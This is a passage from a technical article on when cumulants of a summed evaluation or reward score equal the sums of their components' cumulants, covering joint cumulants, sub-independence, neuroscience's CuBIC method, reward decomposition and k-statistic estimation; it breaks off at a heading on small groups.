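The total is 3 with probability 1/4 and −1 with probability 3/4. Its mean is 0 and its variance is 9/4 + 3/4 = 3, the sum of three variances of 1. Its third cumulant is 27/4 − 3/4 = 6, whereas additivity would make it 0 because each component is symmetric. The gap comes entirely from the joint cumulant κ(X, Y, Z) = E[XYZ] = 1, which appears six times in the expansion of the total's third cumulant.

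The matching variances do not prove that the votes are independent, and assuming independence would give the wrong distribution of totals. Three independent votes would total 3 one time in eight, and −3 equally often. Here the total is 3 one time in four and never −3.

Testing only the fourth cumulant would not help. The total has a fourth cumulant of 21 − 3 × 3² = −6, and each component has one of −2, so the fourth cumulants add exactly. At order 5, the total's cumulant minus the sum of the components' cumulants is −120. Additivity at one order therefore does not guarantee additivity at higher or lower orders.

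### Cancellation between pairs

The variance can also be additive when pairs of components are correlated. Suppose a response earns one point for showing its working, one for a correct answer and one for being short, and half of all responses earn each point. Showing the working has a covariance of +0.1 with correctness and −0.1 with brevity, and correctness and brevity are independent. The gap of order 2 is 2 × (0.1 − 0.1 + 0) = 0, so the variance of the total equals the sum of the three variances, 0.75.

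The following counts for 40 responses have these covariances:

| | Correct, short | Correct, long | Wrong, short | Wrong, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Shows working** | 5 | 9 | 1 | 5 |
| **Does not** | 5 | 1 | 9 | 5 |

Of the 40 responses, 5 earn no points, 15 earn one, 15 earn two and 5 earn all three. Three independent points would produce the same distribution, so in this population the cancellation occurs in every cumulant, not just the variance.

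The dependence shows up when the analyst leaves out brevity. The sum of the remaining two points then has a variance of 0.7, instead of the 0.5 it would have if they were independent. Checking all subsets of the components exposes any cancellation between pairs, because a subset of two contains only one covariance.

### Sub-independence

Components are sub-independent when their total has exactly the distribution it would have if they were independent. Every gap that exists is then zero. *Quantifying Dependence Between Random Vectors* (Yin, 2026) traces the concept to a 1979 note by T. M. Durairajan and distinguishes it from mutual sub-independence, which requires the same of every subset of the components. The three points for working, correctness and brevity are sub-independent but not mutually sub-independent.

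Even two components can be sub-independent without being independent, and then there is no smaller subset to check. Lo (2016), in *A Course on Elementary Probability Theory*, takes an example from Jordan Stoyanov's collection of counterexamples in probability. Two ratings, X and Y, each take the values 1, 2 and 3, with these joint probabilities in eighteenths:

| | Y = 1 | Y = 2 | Y = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
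| **X = 1** | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| **X = 2** | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| **X = 3** | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Every row and every column sums to 6, so each rating is 1, 2 or 3 with probability 1/3. If the ratings were independent, every cell would contain 2. But when X is 1, Y is 3 with probability 1/2 and 2 with probability 1/6. The total still takes the values 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 with probabilities 2/18, 4/18, 6/18, 4/18 and 2/18, the same as under independence. For example, a total of 3 has probability (1 + 3)/18, which equals the (2 + 2)/18 it would have if the ratings were independent.

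The joint cumulants are not all zero. Deviations from the mean of 2 give κ(2,1) = 1/9 and κ(1,2) = −1/9. These cancel in the total but not in the difference X − Y, where the term containing two copies of X changes sign. The third cumulant of the difference is −3/9 − 3/9 = −2/3, but it would be 0 if X and Y were independent.

*Matching marginals and sums* (Griffiths and Hamza, 2019) describes how to build such pairs. The method starts with two independent scores that have the same distribution and multiplies their joint density by 1 + h(x, y) − h(y, x), where h averages to zero over either argument. This moves probability between each pair of values (x, y) and its reverse (y, x), but does not change the distribution of either score or of any quantity that treats them symmetrically. The table has this form, so the total, the product of the ratings, the higher of the two and the size of their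 disagreement |X − Y| all have the distributions that independence would give them. Replacing the sum with another symmetric summary would therefore not reveal the dependence.

Yin proposes an index for sub-independence based on the characteristic function, E[exp(itX)]. It squares the difference between the total's characteristic function and the product of the components' characteristic functions, then combines the result over all t, with more weight on small values of t. The index is zero exactly when the components are sub-independent, so it is also zero for the table. A larger index does not always mean stronger dependence. For two standard normal scores, the index is 1 if one is always the negative of the other, but only about 0.085 if they are identical.

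Sub-independence is enough for some purposes. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that a sum of bounded scores is far from its mean. Yin points out that this inequality and versions of the central limit theorem use only the distribution of the sum. An error bar for a total is therefore correct for sub-independent components even if they are dependent. Conclusions about the components themselves, such as how often one is high when another is low, require independence.

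Sub-independence lies between independence and zero covariance. Schleißinger (2020), in *A quantum invitation to probability theory*, proves that two sub-independent scores with finite variances have zero covariance. This result does not extend to pairs within a larger total, as the working and correctness points show. The tone score and its square have zero covariance but are not sub-independent.

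Dependence that always points in one direction cannot stay hidden in this way. Yin notes that sub-independence implies independence if, for every pair of thresholds, X and Y exceed their thresholds together at least as often as they would if independent. With finite variances, zero covariance is enough. The covariance equals the integral, over all pairs of thresholds, of the probability of exceeding both minus the product of the separate probabilities. If this difference is never negative, its integral is zero only when the scores are independent. For two 0-or-1 points there is just one such difference, so zero covariance means independence, and two components can be dependent with no gap of order 2 only if at least one takes three or more values.

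### Varying the weights

The difference X − Y exposes the dependence in the table because it changes the weights of the components. More generally, an analyst with the component scores for each case can recompute the gap for aX + bY at any weights a and b, including negative ones, without running another evaluation. Each copy of X in a joint cumulant contributes a factor of a and each copy of Y a factor of b, so

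gap of order n at weights (a, b) = Σ C(n, k) a^k b^(n−k) κ(k, n−k), summed over k from 1 to n − 1.

This is a polynomial in the weights, and its coefficients are the joint cumulants times known constants. The original total gives its value at only one point. There are n − 1 unknown joint cumulants at order n, so computing the gap at n − 1 different ratios of nonzero weights determines all of them. In the rating example, where n = 3, the gap is 0 at (1, 1) and −2/3 at (1, −1). These values give κ(2,1) + κ(1,2) = 0 and κ(1,2) − κ(2,1) = −2/9, so κ(2,1) = 1/9 and κ(1,2) = −1/9, as found above.

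Comparing the sum and the difference is not always enough. Griffiths and Hamza discuss another of Stoyanov's examples, a pair of dependent scores that are each standard normal. Their joint density is that of independent scores multiplied by

1 + c·xy(x² − y²)·exp(−(x² + y²)/2),

where c is a positive constant no larger than e²/8. The sum is normal with a variance of 2, just as under independence. Changing the sign of y merely reverses the sign of the extra term, so the difference is normal with a variance of 2 as well. But at c = e²/8, the combination 2X + Y has a fourth cumulant of about 4.2, where independence would give 0.

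The polynomials for these examples show which weights hide each dependence. For three components, the weights are a, b and c in the order listed.

| Components | Order | Gap at varied weights | Weights that hide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two votes and their agreement | 3 | 6abc | Any weight is zero |
| Working, correctness, brevity | 2 | 0.2a(b − c) | b = c, or a = 0 |
| Two ratings from 1 to 3 | 3 | ab(a − b)/3 | a = b, or either is zero |
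| Stoyanov's normal pair | 4 | 0.69ab(a² − b²) | a = b or a = −b, or either is zero |

The table also shows that changing the weights of a reward can change whether its cumulants add. With equal weights, the cumulants of the two ratings add. If a designer doubles the weight of the first rating, the third cumulant has a gap of 2/3, even though the ratings have not changed.

A polynomial that is not identically zero is zero only on a thin set of weights, such as the lines a = b and a = −b. Weights chosen at random from a continuous range therefore almost surely give a nonzero gap at any order where a joint cumulant is nonzero. The gap may still be small if the weights are close to such a line. For the two ratings, weights of 1 and 1.01 give a gap of only −0.003. Testing clearly different ratios, some positive and some negative, is safer than slightly varying the original weights.

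### When vanishing joint cumulants prove independence

If the gaps are zero at all weights and all orders, every joint cumulant that mixes components is zero. For bounded scores, this proves that the components are independent. Bonnier, Oberhauser and Szabó (2023), in *Kernelized Cumulants*, attribute the result to a 2006 paper by Jammalamadaka and colleagues. With three or more components, the condition must cover the joint cumulants of every subset, not just those that contain all the components. For example, if Z is independent of both X and Y, every joint cumulant involving all three is zero even when X and Y are dependent.

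The proof for two components has three steps. First, if all the mixed joint cumulants are zero, the series for log E[exp(sX + tY)] has no terms containing both s and t. E[exp(sX + tY)] is then the product of a series in s and a series in t, so E[X^j Y^k] = E[X^j]E[Y^k] for all powers j and k. Second, adding up such terms gives E[p(X)q(Y)] = E[p(X)]E[q(Y)] for any polynomials p and q. Third, as Schleißinger argues, polynomials can approximate other bounded functions when the scores stay within a fixed interval. The equation therefore extends to functions that are 1 when a score lies in a given range and 0 otherwise. This means the probability that X and Y both lie in given ranges is the product of the separate probabilities, so X and Y are independent.

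Only the third step requires boundedness. Over the whole real line, every nonconstant polynomial grows without limit, and rare but enormous scores can make the average approximation error large. The moments may then not determine the distribution. *Ten Lectures on the Moment Problem* (2020) reproduces an example that Thomas Stieltjes found in 1894. It starts from the lognormal distribution, the distribution of exp(Z) for a standard normal Z, which has n-th moment exp(n²/2). Multiplying its density by 1 + c·sin(2π ln x), with c between −1 and 1, changes the distribution but none of its moments. Substituting ln x = n + t in the n-th moment leaves the sine unchanged, because n is a whole number. The sine term therefore contributes a multiple of the integral of sin(2πt) times a bell curve centered at zero, which is zero because the positive and negative halves cancel.

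The same device in two variables defeats the varied-weights check. Let f be the lognormal density, and give X and Y the joint density

f(x) f(y) [1 + sin(2π ln x) sin(2π ln y)].

Each score on its own is lognormal. The extra term contributes nothing to any E[X^j Y^k], so every joint cumulant and every gap is zero, whatever the weights. But the scores are dependent, because the fractional parts of ln X and ln Y fall in the same half of the interval from 0 to 1 about 70% of the time, compared with 50% under independence.

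The result also holds for unbounded components, provided E[exp(t|X|)] is finite for some positive t, and likewise for the other components. Lognormal scores do not satisfy this condition. Normal scores do, which is why unequal weights reveal the dependence in Stoyanov's pair.

For scores with heavier tails, an analyst can first map each component to a bounded range with a one-to-one function such as x/(1 + |x|). The mapped scores are independent exactly when the originals are, so the check applies to them. However, as Bilandzic and colleagues emphasize, transforming a variable changes its cumulants. Gaps found with the mapped scores can therefore establish dependence but do not explain the size of a gap in the original total. Bonnier and colleagues develop a more general version that replaces each score with features from a bounded kernel, a function that measures how similar two scores are.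 Under mild conditions, the joint cumulants of these features identify independence even when the scores are unbounded.

For many practical scores, a finite number of joint cumulants is enough to test for independence. If a component takes only m values, any function of it is a polynomial of degree at most m − 1, so higher powers add no information. The two ratings each take three values, so the analyst needs only κ(1,1), κ(2,1), κ(1,2) and κ(2,2), which are 0, 1/9, −1/9 and 0. With five pass-or-fail components, no component needs to appear more than once in a joint cumulant, so the analyst needs 26 joint cumulants of orders 2 to 5, one for each subset of two or more components.

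## What the total alone cannot show

An analyst needs the score of every component in every case to compute an additivity gap. Developers who write a reward as an explicit sum can record these scores, but a leaderboard may publish only an average, and a reward model returns a single number. Even without the component scores, the distribution of the total limits which independent components could have produced it, and assumptions about the components can narrow the possibilities further.

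### One total, many possible components

The two independent checks from earlier, with pass rates of 0.5 and 0.2, give a total of 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. The total's first four cumulants are 0.7, 0.41, 0.096 and −0.1186. Subtracting any four numbers from these splits them into two lists that add up to the original. There are infinitely many such splits, so the existence of one is no evidence of independent components. Many of the splits look realistic. For example, halving each cumulant gives 0.35, 0.205, 0.048 and −0.0593, which are the first four cumulants of some distributions.

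Dependent components can also produce exactly the same distribution of the total. That distribution determines how often a program passes both checks (0.1), neither (0.4) and exactly one (0.5), but not how the 0.5 divides between the two checks.

| Passes only the first | Passes only the second | Pass rates | Sum of variances | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 and 0.2 | 0.41 | 0 |
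| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.35 and 0.35 | 0.455 | −0.0225 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.6 and 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.04 |

The checks are independent in the first row. In the second, passing one makes passing the other less likely. In the third, every program that passes the second check also passes the first. The total has the same distribution in all three rows, and therefore the same cumulants at every order, so no statistic computed from the total can distinguish the rows.

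### Totals with few values

Some totals cannot be the sum of two independent, non-constant components. Suppose X takes at least two values, a < b, and Y takes at least two, c < d. If X and Y are independent, every combination of these values can occur, so X + Y takes at least three values, a + c < a + d < b + d. A 0-or-1 score takes only two values, so it cannot be such a sum.

A score with only two possible values cannot be the sum of two independent parts that both vary. This is true of a coin toss as well as of a pass/fail verdict on a complicated program, so it reflects the scale of the score, and we can infer little from it about what the score measures. Each additional independent part that varies adds at least one more possible value to the total, so a whole-number rating from 1 to 5 can have at most four such parts.

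If the total takes the values 0, 1 and 2, two independent components must each take exactly two values, one point apart, because anything else would produce a fourth value. Apart from a constant that can be moved from one component to the other, each scores 0 or 1, with pass rates p and q. For the two checks, pq = 0.1 and (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.4, so p + q = 0.7. The only solution is 0.5 and 0.2, in either order, so no two independent components of this total have the halved cumulants.

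For the compile-and-test score, the probabilities of 0, 1 and 2 are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. Independent points would need pq = 0.4 and p + q = 1.2, but two numbers that sum to 1.2 have a product of at most 0.36. This total therefore cannot be a sum of non-constant independent components, and an analyst can establish that without seeing any component scores. When a solution does exist, as for the two checks, the actual components may still be dependent.

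### Normal and Poisson totals

If the total of two independent components is normal, both components must be normal, as Harald Cramér proved in 1936. A normal total's cumulants beyond the second are all zero, so the components' third cumulants must cancel, and so must their fourth, fifth and so on. Components that are not normal can cancel at some orders, as the third cumulants of two checks with pass rates of 20% and 80% do, but not at every order. According to *Three remarkable properties of the Normal distribution* (2018), Paul Lévy had stated Cramér's result in 1935.

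The proof uses complex values of t. Shift the scores so that their means are zero, and let σ² be the variance of the total. Independence gives

E[exp(tX)] · E[exp(tY)] = exp(σ²t²/2).

The right-hand side is finite and never zero, so the same is true of each factor on the left. This makes log E[exp(tX)] differentiable throughout the complex plane. For real t, E[exp(tY)] is at least 1 because Y has a mean of zero, so E[exp(tX)] is at most exp(σ²t²/2), and its logarithm grows no faster than t². By an extension of Liouville's theorem in complex analysis, such a function is a polynomial of degree at most two. The coefficients of t³ and higher powers, which determine the cumulants beyond the second, are therefore zero, so X is normal. The same argument applies to Y.

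The theorem does not determine the variances of the components. A normal total with a variance of 1 could be the sum of independent normal scores with variances of 0.5 and 0.5, or 0.9 and 0.1. The theorem also does not apply to dependent components. For example, any normal total S with a mean of zero is the sum of its positive part, max(S, 0), and its negative part, min(S, 0), neither of which is normal. The theorem does imply that if a total is normal and one component is not, such as a pass-or-fail point, then that component depends on the rest of the total.

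Real scores are at best approximately normal. *Stability of Bernstein's Theorem and Soft Doubling for Vector Gaussian Channels* (2022) restates a theorem by Sapogov for this case. If the probability that the total falls below a threshold is close to the normal value at every threshold, then each independent component is close, in the same sense, to a normal distribution with roughly the component's mean and variance. *Stability of Cramer's Characterization of Normal Laws in Information Distances* (2015) proves a version that uses relative entropy, a stricter measure of closeness, when a little independent normal noise is added to each component.

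These approximate results are weak for components that contribute little variance. A model's average over the 164 HumanEval problems can be very close to normal even though its score on each problem is 0 or 1. If the problems are independent and equally hard, each contributes less than 1% of the variance, too little for its shape to noticeably affect the shape of the total. The theorem is more informative about large components, such as the averages over two halves of the benchmark with 82 problems each, which are both close to normal.

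Dmitrii Raikov proved a similar theorem for the Poisson distribution, which describes how many events occur in a fixed period if they happen independently at a constant average rate. All its cumulants equal its mean. If a Poisson total is the sum of two independent components, both are Poisson, apart from a constant added to one and subtracted from the other. Suppose the number of responses that a safety filter flags each day is Poisson with a mean of 6. If the filter has two categories with independent counts, each count is Poisson, but the means could be 3 and 3 or 1 and 5. Dependent components need not be Poisson. For example, the total is also the sum of an indicator, which is 1 if there are any flags that day and 0 otherwise, and the number of flags after the first.

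### Inferring correlation from summed spike counts

The cumulants of a total can reveal dependence between its components, given a strong enough model of those components. The closest working precedent comes from neuroscience, where Benjamin Staude, Stefan Rotter and Sonja Grün introduced CuBIC (cumulant-based inference of higher-order correlations) in 2009. Neurons signal by brief electrical pulses called spikes, and CuBIC looks for evidence that groups of neurons fire together. There are about 10³⁰ possible groups among 100 neurons, far too many to examine separately. CuBIC therefore divides a recording into short time bins and counts all the spikes in each bin, regardless of which neuron fired them. In the terms used here, the population is the set of bins, the components are the counts for individual neurons, and the score is their total.

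CuBIC assumes a compound Poisson model, in which events occur at random moments at a constant average rate and each event makes one or more neurons fire simultaneously. The size of an event is the number of neurons that fire. If all events have size 1, the neurons are independent. In this model, some joint cumulant involving m different neurons is nonzero exactly when events of size m or more occur. The order of correlation is therefore the size of the largest events.

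Let μk be the mean number of events of size k in a bin. The number of such events is Poisson, so all its cumulants equal μk, and each event adds k spikes to the total. Events of different sizes are independent, so the rule for weighted totals gives

κn = 1ⁿμ1 + 2ⁿμ2 + 3ⁿμ3 + ….

The inference relies on an inequality. Suppose no event is larger than L. For every whole number k from 1 to L, the product k(k − 1)(k − L) is zero or negative, which rearranges to k³ − k² ≤ L(k² − k). Multiplying by μk and summing over k gives

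κ3 − κ2 ≤ L(κ2 − κ1).

If the ratio (κ3 − κ2)/(κ2 − κ1) is greater than L, some events in the model must be larger than L. The second cumulant alone gives a weaker bound, κ2 ≤ Lκ1.

The developers tested the method on three simulated 100-second recordings of 100 neurons, which fired 10 times a second on average. In each recording, 30 neurons had pairwise correlations of 0.01 and the other 70 were independent. The recordings differed only in whether the correlation came from frequent small events or rare large ones. The table gives the cumulants that the formula implies for 5-millisecond bins, followed by the minimum order that CuBIC inferred.

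| Size of joint events | Joint events per second | κ1 | κ2 | κ3 | Minimum order inferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 43.5 | 5 | 5.4 | 6.3 | 2 |
| 7 | 2.07 | 5 | 5.4 | 8.5 | 7 |
| 15 | 0.41 | 5 | 5.4 | 11.9 | 13 |

The means and variances are essentially the same, so tests based on the second cumulant gave a minimum order of 2 for every recording. The third cumulants are very different, and their exact values give ratios of 2, 7 and 15. CuBIC uses estimates from a finite recording, so it rejects a limit L only if the estimated third cumulant exceeds the largest value that L allows by more than sampling error would explain. This is why it stopped at 13 in the last row. Tests based on the fourth cumulant did not raise any of the bounds. In repeated simulations with events of 30 neurons, about 90% of the inferred minimums were between 20 and 24.

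The method gives only a lower bound on the order. *Methods for identification of spike patterns in massively parallel spike trains* (Quaglio, Rostami and colleagues, 2018) points out that the method does not identify the neurons involved and that it needs long recordings with stable statistics. The developers recommended at least 10,000 bins, while Quaglio and colleagues put the requirement at 100,000.

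### When the model is wrong

The inequality holds only for the compound Poisson model. Its joint events can only make neurons fire together, so it cannot represent negatively correlated components. The model also implies that κ1 ≤ κ2 ≤ κ3, which most evaluation scores violate because the variance of a pass-or-fail point is smaller than its mean. The total of the two independent checks has a mean of 0.7 and a variance of 0.41, so κ2 − κ1 is negative and the ratio gives no bound. An analyst could consider the method for counts of rare events, such as guardrail violations, but not for ordinary benchmark totals.

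Changes in the underlying rate cause a less visible error. In simulations from 2010, CuBIC's developers let the firing rates of 50 neurons rise and fall together in a smooth wave between 0 and 20 spikes a second. There were no joint events, so the neurons were independent at any given rate. Pooling time bins with different rates makes the neurons' counts dependent, just as pooling easy and hard problems makes correctness and brevity dependent. The first three cumulants of the total were about 2.5, 5.6 and 11.9, which give a ratio of about 2, and CuBIC indicated events involving at least two neurons. When the rate followed a skewed gamma distribution instead, the cumulants were about 2.5, 5 and 15, and the method indicated events involving at least four neurons. Both results were wrong, because the dependence in the pooled counts came from the shared changes in rate.

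The developers then adapted the method to allow for changing rates. An analyst must specify a family of distributions for the rate, because an unrestricted rate could have an arbitrarily large third cumulant and so account for any total. The adapted method found no joint events in the wave simulation when it allowed for a wave. In the gamma simulation, it found none when it allowed for a gamma distribution, but it still indicated joint events involving at least four neurons when it allowed only for a uniform one. The conclusion therefore depends on the chosen family of distributions, which the total cannot confirm.

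The measuring equipment can also create dependence. In *The effect of data preprocessing on spike correlation analysis results*, Oberste-Frielinghaus, Ito and Grün (2026) used the compound Poisson model to simulate electrical interference that adds false simultaneous spikes to several recording channels. The 100 underlying neurons were independent, but a test of pairwise synchrony usually found more simultaneous firing than chance would produce. Deleting every exactly simultaneous spike also removed genuine coincidences, so the neurons then appeared to fire together less often than chance would produce.

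### Learned decompositions of game rewards

Researchers in reinforcement learning have tried to recover components from a total reward without a model as specific as CuBIC's. Grimm and Singh (2019), in *Learning Independently-Obtainable Reward Functions*, start from the same problem, that a total can be split in endlessly many ways. For example, any reward is the sum of n equal shares of itself, or of itself and n − 1 zeros. To choose among these splits, they require that each component be worth pursuing and that an agent pursuing one component collect little of the others.

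One test used a five-by-five grid with a reward in each corner. An agent that reaches a corner collects its reward and moves to a random square. With four components, a successful run of the method assigned one corner to each. With two, it divided the grid into halves. Some runs failed, including one that put all four corners into a single component.

"Independently obtainable" describes what an agent can pursue, and it does not imply statistical independence. The agent can be in only one corner at a time, so it never collects two corners' rewards on the same step. If it collects one on a fraction p of steps and the other on a fraction q, their covariance over steps is −pq. These rewards are separable in Grimm and Singh's sense, yet they would fail the cumulant check over those steps.

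*Distributional Reward Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) assumes that the sub-returns that add up to an agent's return are statistically independent. The agent plays Atari games and predicts the distribution of its return, the sum of its future rewards with later rewards counting for less. A neural network outputs a distribution for each of two or three sub-returns, and the agent combines these by convolution, which gives the distribution of a sum of independent quantities. For example, if two sub-returns can each be 0, 1 or 2, the probability that they total 2 is the sum of the probabilities of the pairs (0, 2), (1, 1) and (2, 0), each calculated by multiplying the two separate probabilities.

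Lin and colleagues acknowledge that sub-returns are usually dependent. They also tried a network that estimates how the distribution of one sub-return changes with the value of another, but the version that assumes independence performed much better. They attribute this to having more samples for each quantity it had to estimate. On six games, with three training runs each, their agent outperformed Rainbow, a leading Atari agent at the time. In *Seaquest*, a submarine shoots sharks and brings rescued divers to the surface, where it also refills its oxygen. One learned component was larger near the surface, and the other was larger when the submarine shot sharks.

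The result shows that the method as a whole can improve learning in these games, but it is weak evidence that the sub-returns are independent. The training signal contains only the total reward, so the network can reduce its error with any components whose convolution fits the total. The method also adds a term that pushes the components apart and represents the game state differently, and either change could account for some of the improvement over Rainbow. The agent chooses the action with the highest expected total, and means add whether or not the components are independent. Errors in the variance or tails therefore need not change its choice, though they would matter more for an agent that had to avoid rare disasters.

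### Several totals with different weights

An analyst may have several totals that weight the same hidden components differently. For example, two published indices might combine the same two unpublished evaluations with different weights. If the components are independent, independent component analysis can often recover them even if the weights are unknown.

*Free Component Analysis* describes a version based on the fourth cumulant. With as many totals as components, and none of the totals redundant, the method first combines the totals into new scores that are uncorrelated and have a variance of 1. If the components also have variances of 1, the new scores differ from them only by a rotation (and possibly a reflection). At an angle θ, a combination of independent components X and Y has the fourth cumulant

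κ4(X cos θ + Y sin θ) = κ4(X) cos⁴θ + κ4(Y) sin⁴θ.

Mixing reduces the size of the fourth cumulant, because cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ is less than 1 unless the combination consists of a single component. For example, if X and Y are independent votes of +1 or −1, each has a fourth cumulant of −2, but their equal mixture, (X + Y)/√2, has a fourth cumulant of only −1. The method therefore finds the combination whose fourth cumulant is furthest from zero, then the next such combination uncorrelated with it. It recovers the components up to their order, sign and scale.

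The method fails when more than one component is normal. Rotating two independent standard normal scores gives another pair of independent standard normal scores, so no statistic can identify the original pair. A single normal component is not a problem, because it is what remains after the method has found the others. Normal components are the only exception in principle, because Georges Darmois and Viktor Skitovich each proved in 1953 that if two different mixtures of the same independent components are independent, every component that appears in both mixtures is normal. The version that uses fourth cumulants also fails when more than one component has a fourth cumulant of zero.

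Independent component analysis assumes independence and returns components even when that assumption is false. Its first step always removes correlation, so an analyst should test the recovered components for other forms of dependence.

### Testing the scoring rule

To test for functional additivity, an analyst has to change the features of a case and observe how the score responds. Let f(a, b) be the score of a case with features a and b. Change the first feature to a′, then the second to b′, then both, and compute

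D = f(a′, b′) − f(a′, b) − f(a, b′) + f(a, b).

If f is a function of a plus a function of b, each term appears in D once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so D is zero. Conversely, if D is zero for every a′ and b′ with a and b held fixed, then f(a′, b′) = f(a′, b) + f(a, b′) − f(a, b), which is a function of a′ plus a function of b′.

Suppose a reward model gives an answer a score of 2.0. Adding a citation raises the score to 2.5, and shortening the original answer raises it to 2.3. An additive rule predicts 2.8 for a short answer with a citation. If the actual score is 3.4, the difference D between the actual and predicted scores is 0.6, and the effect of a citation on the score depends on the answer's length.

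A single comparison covers only the feature values it uses. If one feature has m values and the other has n, a full test needs (m − 1)(n − 1) comparisons. With more than two features, the analyst has to test each pair at every setting of the others. When the score is noisy, the analyst should calculate D from averages over repeated measurements.

The test also requires that the features can change separately. A program can't pass its tests without compiling, so one of the four cases needed to test the compile-and-test score does not exist. No experiment on real programs can then distinguish a rule that gives one point for compiling and one for passing from a rule that gives one point for compiling and one for doing both, because the two rules give every possible program the same score.

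Some scores multiply their components. If the components are positive, taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the cumulant check applies to log X, log Y and log XY. Suppose X is 1 or 2 and Y is 1 or 4, independently and with equal probability. The product is 1, 2, 4 or 8 equally often. In logarithms to base 2, the components have variances of 0.25 and 1, and the product has a variance of 1.25, as additivity requires. On the original scale, the components' variances sum to 2.5 but the product's variance is about 7.2, even though the components are independent. The two-feature test gives D = 8 − 2 − 4 + 1 = 3 on the original scale and 3 − 1 − 2 + 0 = 0 on the logarithmic scale, as expected for a product rule.

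Taking logarithms does not work for a score that can be zero, such as one that multiplies the share of completed objectives by zero after a guardrail violation, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. Adding a small constant to the product first avoids this, but the result is no longer a sum of one term for each component. An analyst who has the components can better check for dependence by comparing the share of objectives completed in runs with and without a violation.

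## Estimating the gap from data

Even with every component score recorded, an analyst usually has only a sample of cases from the population. The estimated gap will then differ from zero by chance, even if the components are independent. The full check has six steps:

1. Fix the population, such as responses to one prompt, prompts, models or repeated runs.
2. Record every component on the same cases, with a label for anything that cases share, such as a prompt or a developer.
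3. Estimate the cumulants of the total and of each component, and the joint cumulants, at orders 2 and 3. Add order 4 only with thousands of cases.
4. Compare the gaps with those that arise after shuffling the components across cases, which makes them independent.
5. Repeat with different weights, some of them negative, to expose dependences that cancel at the original weights.
6. Report an interval for each gap, whether or not the gap is significant.

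Using the same cases for the total and every component gives a more precise estimate of the gap. Suppose two components are independent and standard normal. If the analyst estimates the variances of the total and the two components from three separate samples of n cases, the estimated gap of order 2 has a standard error of about 3.5/√n. If all three estimates come from the same n cases, much of the error cancels and the standard error is about 2/√n. Each separate sample would need three times as many cases to be as precise, and the analyst could not compute joint cumulants directly from separate samples.

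### k-statistics

Replacing the population means in a cumulant formula with sample means gives a biased estimate. For the covariance, the bias comes from the product of the two sample means. This product equals the average of XY over all n² pairings of an X value with a Y value, and in n of those pairings both values come from the same case. Its expected value is therefore E[X]E[Y] + Cov(X, Y)/n, so the covariance estimate is on average (n − 1)/n of the true value.

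k-statistics, which Ronald Fisher introduced in the 1920s, remove this bias at every order. If a, b and c are a case's deviations from the sample means of X, Y and Z, and Σ adds over the n cases, the joint versions of orders 2 and 3 are

k(X, Y) = Σab / (n − 1)
k(X, Y, Z) = n Σabc / ((n − 1)(n − 2)).

Putting X in every place gives k2 = Σa²/(n − 1), the usual sample variance, and k3 = n Σa³/((n − 1)(n − 2)). The fourth is less tidy. With m2 and m4 for the sample averages of a² and a⁴,

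k4 = n²[(n + 1)m4 − 3(n − 1)m2²] / ((n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)).

According to MathWorld's *k-Statistic*, these are the only unbiased estimates of the cumulants that treat all cases alike, and no other unbiased estimate has a smaller variance. For the ten programs in the compile-and-test example, Σab is 0.8, so k(X, Y) is 0.089 and the estimated gap of order 2 is 0.178. The earlier figure of 0.16 came from treating the ten responses as the whole population.

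k-statistics expand in the same way as cumulants. In any sample, k3(X + Y) − k3(X) − k3(Y) equals 3k(X, X, Y) + 3k(X, Y, Y) exactly, not just on average. An analyst can therefore calculate each gap both ways. If the answers differ by more than rounding error, the recorded components do not add up to the recorded total, perhaps because the code clips the total or adds an unrecorded term.

The Python library SciPy calculates single-variable k-statistics up to order 4. *A Tutorial on Multivariate k-Statistics and their Computation* (Smith, 2020) provides a general formula for the joint versions and a library that implements it. The formula has one term for each partition of the variables, so it has 52 terms at order 5 and almost 116,000 at order 10. Smith considers order 5 about the practical limit for an analyst who has to repeat the calculation many times, as the tests below require.

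### How error grows with order

Sampling error usually limits the order of cumulant that can be estimated before computing time does. For normal data with a variance of 1, the r-th k-statistic has a variance of about r!/n, which is 2/n, 6/n and 24/n for orders 2, 3 and 4. A standard error of 0.1 therefore requires 200, 600 and 2,400 cases. The skewness and excess kurtosis of normal data have standard errors of about √(6/n) and √(24/n), or 0.11 and 0.22 at n = 500. In an example from Real Statistics, 20 observations have an excess kurtosis of −1.53. That is further from normal than the −1.2 of a uniform distribution, but the standard error is 1.10, so the value is still compatible with normal data.

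Joint cumulants that mix different components are somewhat easier to estimate. The table gives standard errors for two independent standard normal components, calculated from variance formulas in Schefczik and Hägele (2019), *Ready-to-Use Unbiased Estimators for Multivariate Cumulants*.

| Cases | k(X, Y) | k(X, X, Y) | k3(X) | k4(X) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 1.07 | 2.87 |
| 40 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.85 |
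| 500 | 0.045 | 0.063 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| 5,000 | 0.014 | 0.020 | 0.035 | 0.069 |

For large n, the standard error of k(X, X, Y) is about √(2/n). An estimate is significant at the 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, so an estimate of 0.1 needs about 770 cases to be significant. If the true joint cumulant is 0.1, a sample of that size gives a significant estimate only about half the time. Detecting it with 80% probability takes about 1,570 cases.

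The gaps have larger standard errors than the joint cumulants because the joint cumulants enter them with coefficients of 2, 3, 4 or 6. For the same two components at n = 500, the gaps of orders 2, 3 and 4 have standard errors of 0.09, 0.27 and 0.82.

Scores with heavier tails than the normal distribution need more cases. The variance of k2 is κ4/n + 2κ2²/(n − 1), so if a score has an excess kurtosis of 10, the standard error of its variance estimate is about 2.4 times that for a normal score with the same variance and number of cases. The variance of k3 involves cumulants up to order 6, and that of k4 up to order 8.

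Schefczik and Hägele also found that subtracting the sample mean can help even when the analyst knows the population mean is zero. In that case, the plain average of X³ is an unbiased estimate of the third cumulant, but for standard normal data its variance is 15/n, compared with about 6/n for k3. The variances differ because X³ is the sum of two uncorrelated parts, X³ − 3X and 3X, with variances of 6 and 9, and subtracting the sample mean removes almost all the error from the second part.

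### Small groups and leaderboards

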